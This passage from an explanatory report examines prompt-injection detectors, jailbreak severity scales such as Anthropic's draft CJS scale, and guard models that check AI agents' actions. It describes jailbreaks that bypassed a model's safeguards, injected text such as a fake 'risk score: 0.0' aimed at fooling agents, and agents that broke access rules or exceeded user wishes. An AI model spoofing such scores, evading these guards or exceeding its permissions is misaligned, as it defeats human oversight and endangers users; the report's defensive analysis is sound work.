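| Prompt Guard 2 (22M) | 92.45% | 43.69% |
| Jev | 92.55% | 45.84% |

The Prompt Guards deferred so many inputs to GPT-5.5 that running them first saved little time. They took about 0.04 seconds per input, compared with about 3.9 for GPT-5.5, and the combined systems averaged 3.7 to 3.9 seconds.

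Biswas predicted this kind of result. A policy that defers uncertain inputs won't defer a confident miss until it has deferred nearly everything else. But the large share of attacks in the test also accounts for much of the deferral. The larger Prompt Guard missed 39,119 attacks at a threshold of 0.5, and the 1% target allows only 419 misses. Even if every deferred input were a missed attack and the reviewer caught them all, the system would have to defer 38,700 inputs, or 81% of the total. For Jev, the minimum would be 56%. Most of the gap between that and the actual 92.55% is probably because Jev's uncertainty is a poor guide to its mistakes, since it was the better first-stage detector in other respects.

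Lan and colleagues set the reviewer's threshold to avoid missing attacks. On the data they used to set it, the reviewer caught every attack but blocked 98.6% of harmless inputs, which helps explain why the combined systems blocked so many harmless inputs in the main test.

They also calculated the average loss per input under these policies, using the same loss values as for the payments assistant. It ranged from 1.35 to 1.39. Blocking every input would have given an average loss of only 0.12, because a wrongful block has a loss of 1 and just 12% of the inputs were harmless.

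The policy would also do badly in live traffic. With the larger Prompt Guard, the system decided about 3,860 inputs without a review, so it must have sent at least 1,770 of the 5,630 harmless inputs for review, or 31%. If it treated harmless emails the same way and one email in 1,000 was an attack, reviews and wrongful blocks would cost the payments assistant at least 0.56 per email, while letting every email through would cost 0.10. Aiming to miss no more than 1% of attacks can therefore be worse than having no detector if the detector and reviewer make this many mistakes on harmless inputs.

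### Cutting a bad score into tiers

Suppose a vendor converts Prompt Guard's scores into low, medium and high tiers, with boundaries at the payments assistant's thresholds of 0.005 and 0.5. The attacks that the larger model missed in Biswas's documents had average scores of about 0.002, so they would all be rated "low", along with thousands of ordinary invoices. The tier repeats the score's mistake but makes it harder to notice. A tester with labelled emails can see that a score of 0.002 is too low if 2% of the emails with that score are attacks. The tester can't check a "low" rating this way unless the vendor states what share of low items should be attacks.

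A middle tier for doubtful cases helps only if the detector gives those cases middling scores. Shire and Kim gave one of their detectors 1,472 harmless prompts that discussed security or resembled attacks in other ways. It scored 62.8% of them at 0.1 or below and 32.1% at 0.9 or above. A customer who reviewed prompts scoring between 0.1 and 0.9 and blocked those at 0.9 or above would review about 75 of these harmless prompts and block about 470 without review. Moving the boundaries wouldn't help much. None of the detectors that Shire and Kim trained could, at any threshold, keep an F1 of at least 0.95 while flagging no more than 10% of the harmless prompts taken from public sources.

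Tiers can still be useful if someone measures what share of the documents in each tier are attacks. At its threshold of 0.004, the larger Prompt Guard flagged 47 attacks and about 113 harmless documents in Biswas's set with scams and misinformation. It left 13 attacks and about 665 harmless documents unflagged. Attacks therefore made up 29% of the flagged documents and 1.9% of the unflagged ones, even though every unflagged document scored below 0.4%. Replacing each document's score with the measured rate for its tier would correct the error on average, but it wouldn't help anyone find the 13 missed attacks.

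Those rates must be adjusted for how rare attacks are in live traffic. If one email in 1,000 is an attack and the detector's error rates stay the same, a flagged email has about a 0.54% chance of being an attack, just above the payments assistant's 0.5% threshold for a review. Having a perfect reviewer check the flagged emails would cost about 0.095 per email, compared with 0.10 for letting everything through. If the attacks resembled those in the documents with a changed task, where the detector caught only 31%, a flagged email would have about a 0.2% chance of being an attack. That is below the threshold, so the assistant should ignore the flag.

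## Rating jailbreaks and agent vulnerabilities

Prompt-injection detectors evaluate one text at a time. When someone discovers a new jailbreak, the model's developer also has to assess the technique itself to decide how urgent a fix is and whom to tell. In June 2026, a leading AI model went offline for nearly three weeks because of a dispute over how serious one jailbreak was.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

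The AI developer Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It uses the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic gave only to selected partners because it is so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5 has extra safeguards meant to keep the public from using those abilities. Researchers at Amazon bypassed them and got Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that demonstrated an attack.

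According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the US government learned of Amazon's report and, on 12 June, imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available again the next day.

*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), which the Washington think tank CNAS published while the model was still offline, reports that the government acted after Anthropic didn't immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access. Anthropic called the problem "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak" and said it had seen only verbal evidence. The administration said a "highly credible trusted partner" had reported it. Both statements can be true because Anthropic was describing how much the jailbreak unlocked,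 while the administration was describing how much it trusted the source.

Anthropic then tested weaker models. Several found the same vulnerabilities, and all of them, including the older Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the demonstration attack. Willison (2026) cites Katie Moussouris, who set up Microsoft's first bug bounty, as confirming that the "jailbreak" was a plain request to fix code. Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which wanted its model back, but anyone with access to the report and the other models could repeat the comparison.

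Anthropic argues that without a common severity scale, developers don't know which jailbreaks to fix first and governments don't know when to step in. With such a scale, both sides of the dispute in June could have known to test the weaker models first. But a scale alone wouldn't have settled the dispute, because someone still had to run that test, and Anthropic says its review took place in the two weeks after the ban.

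### Anthropic's draft scale

In early July, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale has five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). A jailbreak's level depends on four axes.

| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | The output greatly speeds up even experts |
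| Breadth | The technique works on one vulnerability | It works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | It takes months of specialist work to find, or a trusted reporter is keeping it secret | It is public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

The rating has four steps.

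1. The rater scores capability gain, from 0 to 4. If the score is 0, the jailbreak is CJS-0 and the rating ends there.
2. Otherwise, the rater scores the other three axes and adds up all four scores.
3. The total determines a provisional level.
4. The rater may raise this level if the rubric seems to understate the danger, but may not lower it.

Anthropic may raise the level if, for example, the jailbreak has produced something dangerous in its own right, such as a new critical flaw in widely used software, if the jailbreak can't be fixed quickly, or if it is much worse in combination with other known jailbreaks. The first reason makes up for a gap in the rubric, since a technique that works on only one vulnerability gets 0 for breadth however bad that vulnerability is.

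On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon technique would be CJS-0. A plain request to fix code is extremely easy to use and discover, but those scores don't count if the capability gain is zero. Anthropic's tests covered the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report, which weaker models could also find, but the same request might have turned up harder ones in other code. The zero rating depends on Anthropic's broader claim that the technique exposed none of the abilities unique to Mythos, which the comparison with weaker models can't support alone.

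Discoverability is also hard to score. CNAS reports that, within six hours of starting, the UK's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, one that works across many kinds of request. If a trusted team keeps such a technique secret, it scores 0 for discoverability under the draft. But another skilled team might find it just as quickly, which is a reason to score it much higher.

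### Why Log4Shell drops to zero

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a flaw disclosed in December 2021 in a widely used Java logging library. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw at that time, when no other tool could, would get a severe rating. A jailbreak that gets a present-day model to find the same flaw would be rated CJS-0, because every vulnerability scanner now detects Log4Shell and the capability gain is therefore zero.

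Log4Shell's CVSS base score, by contrast, is still the maximum of 10.0. CVSS rates what an attacker could do with the flaw, while CJS rates what the attacker gains from the jailbreak. The gain is the better measure for deciding whether to take a model offline, because doing so helps little if attackers can get the same help elsewhere.

A CJS level can therefore go out of date without anyone changing the model. It falls as other tools catch up and rises if a secret technique leaks, so a level means little without a date. Levels could also fall while the overall danger grows. If freely available models become good at finding serious flaws, attackers can do more damage than before, but jailbreaking a leading model to find the same flaws adds nothing and gets a zero.

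If a jailbreak works on several companies' models, each company could rate it CJS-0 by counting the other companies' jailbroken models as existing tools that give attackers the same help. To avoid this, raters would have to compare against what attackers could do if no company's model were vulnerable to the jailbreak.

Other scales avoid the moving baseline. 0DIN, which pays researchers for jailbreaks, scores them from 0 to 10. Its *Jailbreak Evaluation* describes a test that checks a model's answer for specific kinds of information about a biological weapon, and a result of at least 70% qualifies for submission. Two people can run that test and get the same result without surveying every other tool. But the test doesn't measure whether an attacker could have found the same information elsewhere, such as in a library book.

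### Adding points on an exponential scale

Anthropic intends the CJS levels to be exponential, with each one "several times more serious than the last". Yet the rater gets to a level by adding. The two are compatible if the axis scores work like logarithms. Suppose the danger of a jailbreak is a product:

danger = gain × breadth × ease × availability

Adding the scores is correct if each point, on any axis, multiplies the danger by the same amount, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. If each point multiplies the danger by 1.5 and each level spans three points, each level is 1.5³, or about 3.4, times as serious as the one below.

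This also explains why capability gain needs its own rule. If an attacker gains nothing, the product is zero whatever the other factors are. Zero has no finite logarithm, so no ordinary score could lower the total enough, and the rater has to stop instead.

Adding the scores works only if a point means the same on every axis. Suppose one jailbreak gives experts a great deal of help but is secret and awkward to use, and scores 4 for gain, 1 for breadth, 1 for ease and 0 for discoverability. Another gives slight help but is well known and easy to use, and scores 1, 1, 2 and 2. Both total 6 and get the same level. If each point multiplies the danger by 1.5, the first jailbreak's three extra points for gain count as 3.4 times the danger, which exactly offsets the second's three extra points for ease and discoverability. But if the expert help is 100 times as dangerous as the slight help, the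 first jailbreak is about 30 times as serious as the second.

Anthropic calls the draft scale "logarithmic in spirit", which is fair because its steps reflect judgement rather than measured harm. The working group behind CVSS version 4.0 had experts compare classes of flaws in pairs, and Anthropic's partners could do the same with jailbreaks. Those comparisons would test the order of the levels, but working out how many times worse each level is would take data on actual attacks.

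The exponential claim still matters to anyone who counts jailbreaks. If each level is five times as serious as the one below, one critical (CJS-4) jailbreak is as serious as 25 medium (CJS-2) ones. A dashboard that added up the levels would show 4 for one critical jailbreak and 20 for ten medium ones, so the team would wrongly investigate the medium ones first.

### Four categories and a movable boundary

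The same post explains how Anthropic decides which requests Fable 5 should refuse. Classifiers, smaller AI systems that run alongside the model, check requests and replies for dangerous cybersecurity work. Anthropic sorts that work into four categories.

| Category | Examples | Intended response |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
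| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other available models can't | Block until Anthropic can limit access to known professionals |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
| Benign | Debugging, fixing known flaws, analysing logs | Allow |

Three of the table's categories work like action categories, in that each determines the response. Whether Fable 5 answers a low-risk request depends instead on what Anthropic calls the safety margin, a band of probably harmless requests that the classifiers block in case some are harmful. Anthropic can widen or narrow this margin without changing the category definitions, and it made the margin wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

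Suppose a classifier gives a debugging request a 3% chance of being something Anthropic wants to block. The model answers the request if the cutoff is 5%, but the classifier blocks it if the cutoff is 1%. By Elkan's rule, 5% is right if missing a harmful request is 19 times as bad as blocking a harmless one, and 1% is right if it is 99 times as bad. Widening the margin by lowering the cutoff means treating misses as worse than before, and it requires a finer judgement than the four categories provide.

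The right cutoff also depends on what happens after a block. Fable 5 passes blocked requests to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 and tells the user. This does much less harm than a refusal to a user who only wanted help with ordinary code. If the fallback reduces the harm of a wrongful block to a fifth, the 1% cutoff should fall to about 0.2%.

The disruption to legitimate work isn't negligible, though. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* reports that the classifier intervened and switched to Opus 4.8 when Fable 5 was being used to look for jailbreak research for the article. Anthropic also trained a new classifier to deal with Amazon's technique, rather than just moving the boundary. The new classifier blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but flags more harmless coding requests.

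A wide margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks. A technique that only slightly fools the classifiers may get answers only to requests inside the margin, which are probably harmless. Anthropic classed all the Fable 5 jailbreaks reported by 30 June as minor ones of this kind. It considers jailbreaks that unlock one specific harmful behaviour usually low to moderate in severity, and worries most about universal ones.

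Finding vulnerabilities is the hardest activity to categorise because it falls into one of two dual-use categories depending on whether other models could find the same flaw. A classifier may have to decide before anyone knows what flaw the code contains. The high-risk category has a similar problem, because a hired tester and a criminal can ask for the same exploit in the same words. Only the tester has permission, and the text of a request can't prove it. For now, Anthropic blocks both. Checking users' identities would help here much more than better scores would.

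A user who learns only that the classifier blocked a request also can't tell why the request fell in the margin. The classifier may have identified it with high confidence as something slightly risky, such as a scan of public systems, or may have been unable to distinguish between harmless debugging and the start of an exploit.

### Rating a technique and judging a prompt

A CJS level describes a technique, and people can spend days working it out, whereas a classifier has to judge each prompt as it arrives. A detector that recognises a CJS-4 technique should not automatically report the prompt as critical, because two of the CJS axes measure how far a technique could spread, not how much harm one use of it would do. Breadth is the number of tasks the technique works on, and discoverability is how many people can get hold of it. For example, a request for ransomware is no more harmful because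 the attacker copied the jailbreak from a public forum.

Publishing a jailbreak raises the base rate of prompts that use it, so publication belongs in the estimate of likelihood. A detector that also raised severity because of publication would count it twice. The useful measure of an individual prompt's severity is what the attacker is asking for and what the system could do in response.

A technique's CJS level indicates how urgently the developer should fix it, not whether a classifier should allow prompts that use it. A request for working malware is still harmful when it uses a CJS-0 technique, even though the technique gives attackers nothing new.

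### Adding the deployment

Resilient Cyber mainly criticises the CJS scale for leaving out where the model is running. The same jailbreak can have very different consequences in a customer service chatbot and in an agent that controls a company's servers. The article compares the scale to the CVSS base score, which also leaves users to add local details, and predicts that most organisations won't add them.

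Whether the criticism is fair depends on who is harmed. CJS covers people who use a model to attack someone else. An attacker who gets exploit code out of a customer service chatbot can use it anywhere, so the chatbot's lack of privileges doesn't limit the harm. When an attacker hijacks an agent, the harm depends mostly on what that agent can reach. The email assistant that can make payments could do more damage than the one that only writes summaries. A CJS level is a poor guide to that risk, so organisations that run agents need another way to rate it.

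CNAS proposes four axes, three of which resemble Anthropic's: how universal a jailbreak is, how dangerous the content it unlocks is, and how many people can obtain or reproduce it. The fourth, depth, comes closer to addressing agents because it measures whether a jailbreak works for a single exchange, a longer conversation or an extended task that an agent carries out alone. The UK's AI Security Institute needed hours to develop a jailbreak of Fable 5 for single exchanges and days to extend it to agents' tasks, so the same line of attack could have received two different ratings within a week.

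The AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) is designed for agents. OWASP, a non-profit best known for its lists of common security risks in web applications, released version 0.8 in March 2026. It rates vulnerabilities from 0 to 10 in these stages:

1. The rater starts with a CVSS version 4.0 score for the underlying flaw.
2. The rater scores ten "risk amplification factors", which cover features of agents that can make a flaw worse.
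3. These feed into an Agentic AI Risk Score, together with a multiplier for the current threat.
4. A mitigation factor accounts for defences, and the rounded result falls into a severity band.

One OWASP scenario shows why a flaw's ordinary score may not be enough. An agent with high privileges deletes a computer's root directory, either because it misreads an instruction to clear a cache or because an attacker manipulates it. The attacker doesn't need to inject code, because the agent uses a valid command that it has permission to run. The danger comes from the agent's permissions, which are part of the deployment rather than the model. The same mistake would be a nuisance if the agent could delete files only in a temporary folder or had to ask a person before deleting anything.

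Starting from a CVSS score limits how much the agent's features can add to the rating. The network device flaw discussed earlier scores 9.3 in version 4.0, so on a scale that stops at 10 those features can add at most 0.7 points, compared with 4.6 for a flaw scored 5.4. Two agents with the more serious flaw could differ enormously in what they can reach and still score within a point of each other, before any allowance for defences, and both would be critical under the CVSS bands. A list of the agents' permissions would be more useful for deciding which one to shut down first.

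AIVSS also does arithmetic on ordered categories, a practice Spring and colleagues criticized in CVSS. OWASP acknowledges the issue with a caveat about ordinal and interval scales. A half-point increase from an agent's memory counts the same in the total as one from its access to tools, though the two may not be equally harmful.

OWASP ranks ten core risks for agents by severity, as judged by experts. Tool misuse comes first and manipulation of the agent's goals and instructions comes last, whereas OWASP's separate list for language models puts prompt injection first. This is partly because the risks for agents overlap. For example, prompts hidden in a tool's description come under tool misuse. A team that counted only the last entry as prompt injection would badly underestimate how often prompt injection is involved.

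According to Resilient Cyber, the project has also integrated SSVC's decision trees. These suit the way OWASP expects the scores to be used, which is to help decide whether to keep using an agent, limit its features or withdraw it. An agent that can delete a root directory without asking needs its permissions limited whether it scores 8.9 or 9.1.

### Developers rating their own models

Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken*, object that developers grade the jailbreaks of their own models, often by rubrics that outsiders can't see. Companies like to advertise that their models withstood testing, so they have a reason to play down successful attacks. One company might put a jailbreak in its top category while another considers it minor. Both authors have experienced this themselves. Barton-Cooper once reported a universal jailbreak to xAI, with evidence that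 it produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and got only an automated reply.

Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* pays for jailbreaks according to an internal rubric and the company's "sole criteria and discretion". For cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, however, Anthropic has published the draft scale and accepts reports from anyone, without a non-disclosure agreement. Barton-Cooper and Gleave welcome both steps and attribute them to the pressure that followed the suspension.

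The rule that judgement can only raise a level offers some protection against a developer that wants a low rating, but it doesn't apply to the axis scores. A developer that decides an existing tool is good enough can set capability gain to zero, which makes the jailbreak CJS-0 before any provisional level is set. Some CVSS users appear to choose their answers to get the severity they want, and the zero rule would make that easier because it takes only one answer.

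There are still practical reasons to involve the developer. It can see how people use its model and can test a jailbreak on the version without safeguards, which outsiders usually can't. A government rater may also be biased or wrong. In June, the government imposed the most drastic response available, but the later tests suggest that the reported technique gave attackers little or nothing new.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that developers publish their rubrics and let researchers appeal to an independent expert. A developer could overrule the expert only with its leadership's approval, and would have to include such cases in published statistics. In the longer term, Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an outside body to grade jailbreaks for the whole industry. CNAS would give the task to two US agencies, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency, which would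 reproduce each attack and try it on other companies' models. That would directly test capability gain, the most important axis. Resilient Cyber would prefer an existing standards group and calls AIVSS the most natural choice, though Resilient Cyber's author is a founding member of AIVSS, as are people from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft.

An independent rater would remove the conflict of interest, but raters would still disagree. Wunder and colleagues found that people using CVSS often change even their own ratings, though they have nothing to gain. A sensible trial of CJS would have several teams, including the developer, rate the same jailbreaks separately. Consistently lower ratings from the developer would be evidence of bias. If the independent teams also disagreed with each other, the rubric would need revision first.

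The idea has since spread beyond Anthropic and its partners. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, reported in November that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had proposed a CVSS-style rating based on capability gains, scope and ease of deployment. Those criteria closely match three of Anthropic's axes. A shared rating could prevent companies from assigning very different severities to the same jailbreak, but the Forum's members are the companies whose models would be rated.

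## How AI agents act on labels, scores and instructions

People use CJS levels to decide what to do about a jailbreak, but often no person reads the output of a detector that protects an AI agent. Either ordinary code acts on the output, or the agent reads it and decides what to do.

### Enforcing a finding or passing it to the agent

Suppose a detector gives an email a calibrated score of 0.02. For the payments assistant described earlier, any email scoring between 0.005 and 0.5 should go to a reviewer. A few lines of code can compare the score with those thresholds and hold the email. A number works well because code applies the thresholds the same way every time, and the assistant's owner can change them without modifying the detector.

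Alternatively, the system can add the score to the agent's context, which is the text the model reads before choosing its next step. The agent then needs to know that a higher score means an attack is more likely, not more severe, and which threshold applies. The text "risk score: 0.02" does not include any of this information. Most readers would wrongly conclude from such a low number that the email is safe for an assistant that can make payments.

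The agent also has to know which text to trust. An attacker could write "risk score: 0.0" in an email being scored, and the agent would see this fake score next to the real one. Code that takes the score directly from the detector doesn't read the fake one.

*DreamGuard* (2026) describes a system that scores each action an agent proposes for immediate danger and for risk that has built up over earlier steps. A calibrated rule turns the scores into "pass", "hold" or "block", and the system enforces that decision before the action runs, so the agent never has to interpret a number. The guard model in *OSGuard* (2026) watches agents that operate a computer. It rates each action as allowed, unrelated to the task, or unsafe, and only allowed actions run. The agent can't overrule a block, but it gets written feedback that it can use to propose a different action.

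Claude Code is a widely used coding agent, and its auto mode lets it act without asking the user to approve each step. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a probe scans files, web pages and other tool results before Claude reads them. If a result looks like a prompt injection, the probe adds a warning for Claude to treat the content as suspect and return to what the user asked for. Anthropic doesn't mention a score or a tier in this warning.

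A separate classifier checks the riskier actions before they run and can block them. If it blocks an action, Claude receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer approach and not to work around the restriction. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, the system stops Claude and asks a person.

The classifier sees the user's messages and Claude's actions, but not Claude's explanations or tool results. This makes it hard for Claude or an attacker to manipulate the classifier into allowing an action. The probe's warning lacks this protection because the agent that reads it also reads the attacker's text.

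The classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees' agents. If errors were independent, a long task with 100 such actions would have a 33% chance of at least one wrongful block, so a block sends Claude back to try again instead of ending the session. The classifier also missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic doesn't report how often the probe's warning stops an injection from working, so its results are more informative about enforcement than about advice.

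### How language models read probability words

If a detector tells an agent that an email is "likely" an attack, the agent has to work out how likely that is. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 language models to turn 11 probability expressions into numbers from 0 to 100, and compared the answers with averages from 20 studies of people.

The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people but rated most of them as somewhat more probable, which errs on the side of caution for an attack warning. The biggest difference was for "possible", which averaged about 51 for models and 37 for people. On a consistent scale, the numbers for "likely" and "unlikely" should add up to 100. They added up to about 96 for models and 85 for people, so the models were more consistent in this respect.

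Different models still gave different answers. Asking for an explanation made each model's answers steadier but increased the differences between models, so a warning that works with one agent may need rewording for another. Petridis and colleagues also had each model choose a phrase for a number and then, in a separate query, turn the phrase back into a number. Most models were reasonably consistent, but a few did no better than chance. If one of these models summarised a detector's score in words for a second agent, the second agent could infer a very different level of risk.

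In early tests, some models reversed the scale and used higher numbers for less likely events, so the researchers stated the direction in every prompt. A developer who passes Cloudflare's scores to an agent would need to do the same, because a Cloudflare score of 5 out of 99 means that a prompt is probably an attack.

These experiments tested words on their own, but context can change how a model reads them. Petridis and colleagues report that Belem and colleagues found that models assign a higher probability to the same expression when it accompanies a statement they already believe. The effect was much larger than in people. A warning that an invoice is "likely" an attack matters most when an agent has already accepted the invoice as genuine, but this effect might lead the agent to discount it.

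Severity may also affect how an agent interprets words for likelihood. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) reviews studies in which people took the same probability words to mean a higher likelihood when the consequences were worse. If models have picked up this habit from human writing, telling an agent that an attack would be severe could also make it judge the attack more likely. Giving likelihood as a number would avoid some of this ambiguity, but even an agent that reads the number correctly may not know how to respond.

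### Proceed, update or refuse

Several research groups have tried telling the agent what to do instead of how dangerous something is. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation*, introduced TRIAD, a system in which a guard model checks each step that an agent plans. The guard, Tri-Guard, chooses one of three decisions:

- **Proceed:** the action runs.
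- **Update:** the action doesn't run, and the agent revises its plan using the guard's written feedback. The guard then checks the new plan, and this can happen up to three times per step.
- **Refuse:** the agent must explain that it can't comply and must not use any tools.

The "update" decision is for harmless tasks that an attacker has contaminated. If the email assistant planned to forward ten invoices because of the hidden instruction, it would receive feedback that the instruction came from the email, not the user. The assistant could then drop that step and carry on with the invoice.

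The researchers tested TRIAD on Agent Security Bench, which pairs 51 ordinary tasks with 40 attacker instructions. They also put a rival guard, TS-Guard, into the same system. The table shows results for attacks hidden in the data that tools return. An attack counts as successful if the agent uses the attacker's tool even once.

| Agent | Tasks completed: no guard | TS-Guard | Tri-Guard | Attacks succeeded: no guard | TS-Guard | Tri-Guard |
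|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 1.57% | 0.59% | 61.59% | 99.49% | 4.24% | 6.05% |
| Kimi-2.5 | 57.72% | 30.61% | 75.14% | 60.17% | 4.38% | 7.70% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 36.39% | 13.21% | 81.25% | 88.72% | 4.00% | 6.08% |
| GPT-5.1 | 70.42% | 52.28% | 72.75% | 27.43% | 3.50% | 11.37% |

Both guards stopped most attacks, but with TS-Guard the agents also often abandoned the user's task. Qwen3-32B refused 95% of the time with TS-Guard and 14% with Tri-Guard. The difference was much smaller for GPT-5.1, which completed most tasks when it had no guard. Attacks on GPT-5.1 were more than three times as likely to succeed with Tri-Guard as with TS-Guard.

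Which guard is better depends on how the loss from a successful attack compares with the loss from an unfinished task. Suppose an unfinished task has a loss of 1. With GPT-5.1, Tri-Guard completes about 20 more tasks per 100 but lets through about 8 more attacks, so it is the better choice if a successful attack has a loss below about 2.6. With Qwen3-32B, the break-even loss is about 34. On these figures, Tri-Guard would suit the summariser with any of the four agents, since a missed attack there has a loss of 2. TS-Guard would suit the payments assistant, where the loss is 100.

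However, every task in this test contained an attack. When attacks are rare, the rate at which a guard disrupts harmless tasks matters more, and the evidence is mixed. Tri-Guard barely reduced completion of the 51 tasks when they contained no attacks. But on the harmless tasks in another benchmark, AgentHarm, the four agents refused at most 4% without a guard and 12–19% with Tri-Guard, about the same as with TS-Guard.

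### What the comparison leaves open

The comparison in these results is at most between two sets of categories, so it doesn't show that action categories work better than scores. Sun and colleagues describe TS-Guard as producing a scalar rating that a fixed threshold turns into a yes-or-no verdict. But Mou, Xue and colleagues (2026), who built TS-Guard, describe its rating in *ToolSafe* as a choice between safe, controversial and unsafe.

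The guards also differ in their training and in the feedback they write. Tri-Guard was trained on agents' records that GPT-5.4 had annotated with feedback and one of the three decisions, so its training closely matched its job in TRIAD. The agent's instructions differed too. After an "update" from Tri-Guard, the agent had to revise its plan and received advice on how to use each part of the feedback. With guards that weren't trained on the three decisions, the agent was told that the feedback didn't specify how severe the problem was, and it had to choose between refusing and revising.

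To separate the effect of the categories from that of the training, Sun and colleagues gave the same three options to Tri-Guard's base model, which lacked the special training. With the base model as its guard, Qwen3-32B completed only 4.8% of its tasks, because the guard instructed it to refuse most of the contaminated plans. Adding an "update" category was therefore not enough without a guard that could recognise when to use it.

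TRIAD also raised the average time per step for Qwen3-32B from 1.9 to 7.0 seconds. Long exchanges between the guard and the agent were rare, though. Of 1,885 "update" decisions, 93% were resolved after one revision and 2.5% reached the limit.

### Giving the agent a reason

Mou and colleagues ran a more controlled test of what an agent should receive. TS-Guard's full output contains a short analysis, judgments on whether the user's request is harmful and whether the planned action is linked to an injected instruction, and a safety rating. They gave one agent the full output and then only the rating, keeping the guard and the tasks the same.

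| What the agent received | Attacks succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No guard | 86.5% | 52.3% |
| Rating only | 26.0% | 52.5% |
| Full output | 7.0% | 58.1% |

The rating alone prevented most attacks, but nearly four times as many attacks succeeded as with the full output. An agent that is told only that its plan is "unsafe" has to guess which part is at fault. It might change the address it forwards the invoices to but still follow the rest of the attacker's instruction. A link to the injected instruction makes the right correction much clearer.

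The same paper compares giving the agent feedback with ending the task. When TS-Guard ended the task after detecting an attack, GPT-4o completed 21% of its tasks on AgentDojo and 1.0% of attacks succeeded. When the agent received TS-Guard's feedback and could try again, it completed 43% of its tasks and 1.2% of attacks succeeded. The version that ended the task also screened inputs with Prompt Guard 2, so part of the difference may come from that filter. With a smaller Qwen agent, feedback raised completion only from 36% to 43%.

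Of the available experiments, Mou and colleagues' comes closest to testing output formats directly, but it compares a category alone with the same category plus reasons. A brief search found no experiment that gives one agent the same finding both as a tier and as a number. Such a test would need to hold the explanation constant, because these results suggest that the explanation could easily have a larger effect than the format.

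### Advice that changes actions without making them safer

*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares advisory and enforced versions of a guardrail. A second model predicted the consequences of an agent's planned action and estimated its risk. In the advisory version, the agent could ask for a prediction but did not have to follow it. In the enforced version, the system checked every eligible action, blocked those it predicted to be too risky, and asked the agent for a new plan.

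The table shows scores from 0 to 100 on HarnessAudit, a set of office-style tasks with rules about which tools and information the agent may use. The safety score falls as the agent breaks more rules or breaks them more seriously.

| Agent | Safety: no prediction | Advice | Enforced | Completion: no prediction | Advice | Enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 83.6 | 84.4 | 82.4 |
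| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 88.1 | 88.2 | 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 85.7 | 84.2 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 89.8 | 83.3 | 85.2 |

Enforcement improved safety for all four agents, while advice made two of them slightly less safe. Agents asked for advice in 25–47% of runs. They changed their next action after 88–95% of consultations, but the researchers recorded a correction from unsafe to safe in only 0–20% of cases. The last two ranges have different denominators, and some of the original actions may have been safe already, so the low correction rate doesn't mean the other changes were useless. Still, a developer can't judge advice by how often the agent changes its action after receiving it.

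Enforcement used about 6.3 times as many tokens as running the agent without predictions, and two of the agents completed noticeably fewer tasks. Enforcement also worked less well on a set of simulated household tasks, where the share of tasks completed with confirmed safety rose from 20% to 33% for Gemini but fell for the other three agents.

Some of these differences could be noise. On the household tasks, GPT-5.6-Terra never asked for advice, but its share of confirmed safe completions was 5.5 percentage points lower in the advisory version than without predictions. The drop must have come from chance or from the presence of the advice tool, so other changes of a similar size are weak evidence.

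The agents' written reasoning suggests that a risk score can mislead an agent into treating a prediction of no risk as verification that an action is safe. Two agents did this after receiving a score of 0.0. One had prepared a public post and wrote, "This supports proceeding with the publish," though earlier checks had already justified publishing. The other took the score as clearance to file a compliance report and, according to the benchmark, broke an access rule.

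Prompt-injection detectors often score the attacks they miss close to zero. An agent that sees 0.001 next to a malicious email might trust the email more than if it had received no score. It may be safer to hide low scores from the agent.

Enforcement can also fail if the threshold is wrong. In one household task, an agent tried to pour water into a mug beside a live power strip. The system blocked the action and advised switching off the strip, but the simulation didn't allow that. When the agent proposed pouring again, the system estimated the risk at 0.45 and allowed it because the threshold was 0.7. The pour then failed the safety check. If the estimate is a probability of harm, Elkan's rule makes 0.7 the right threshold only when a wrongful block is about 2.3 times as bad as the harm, which is hard to justify for water near live electricity.

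### When the explanation is wrong

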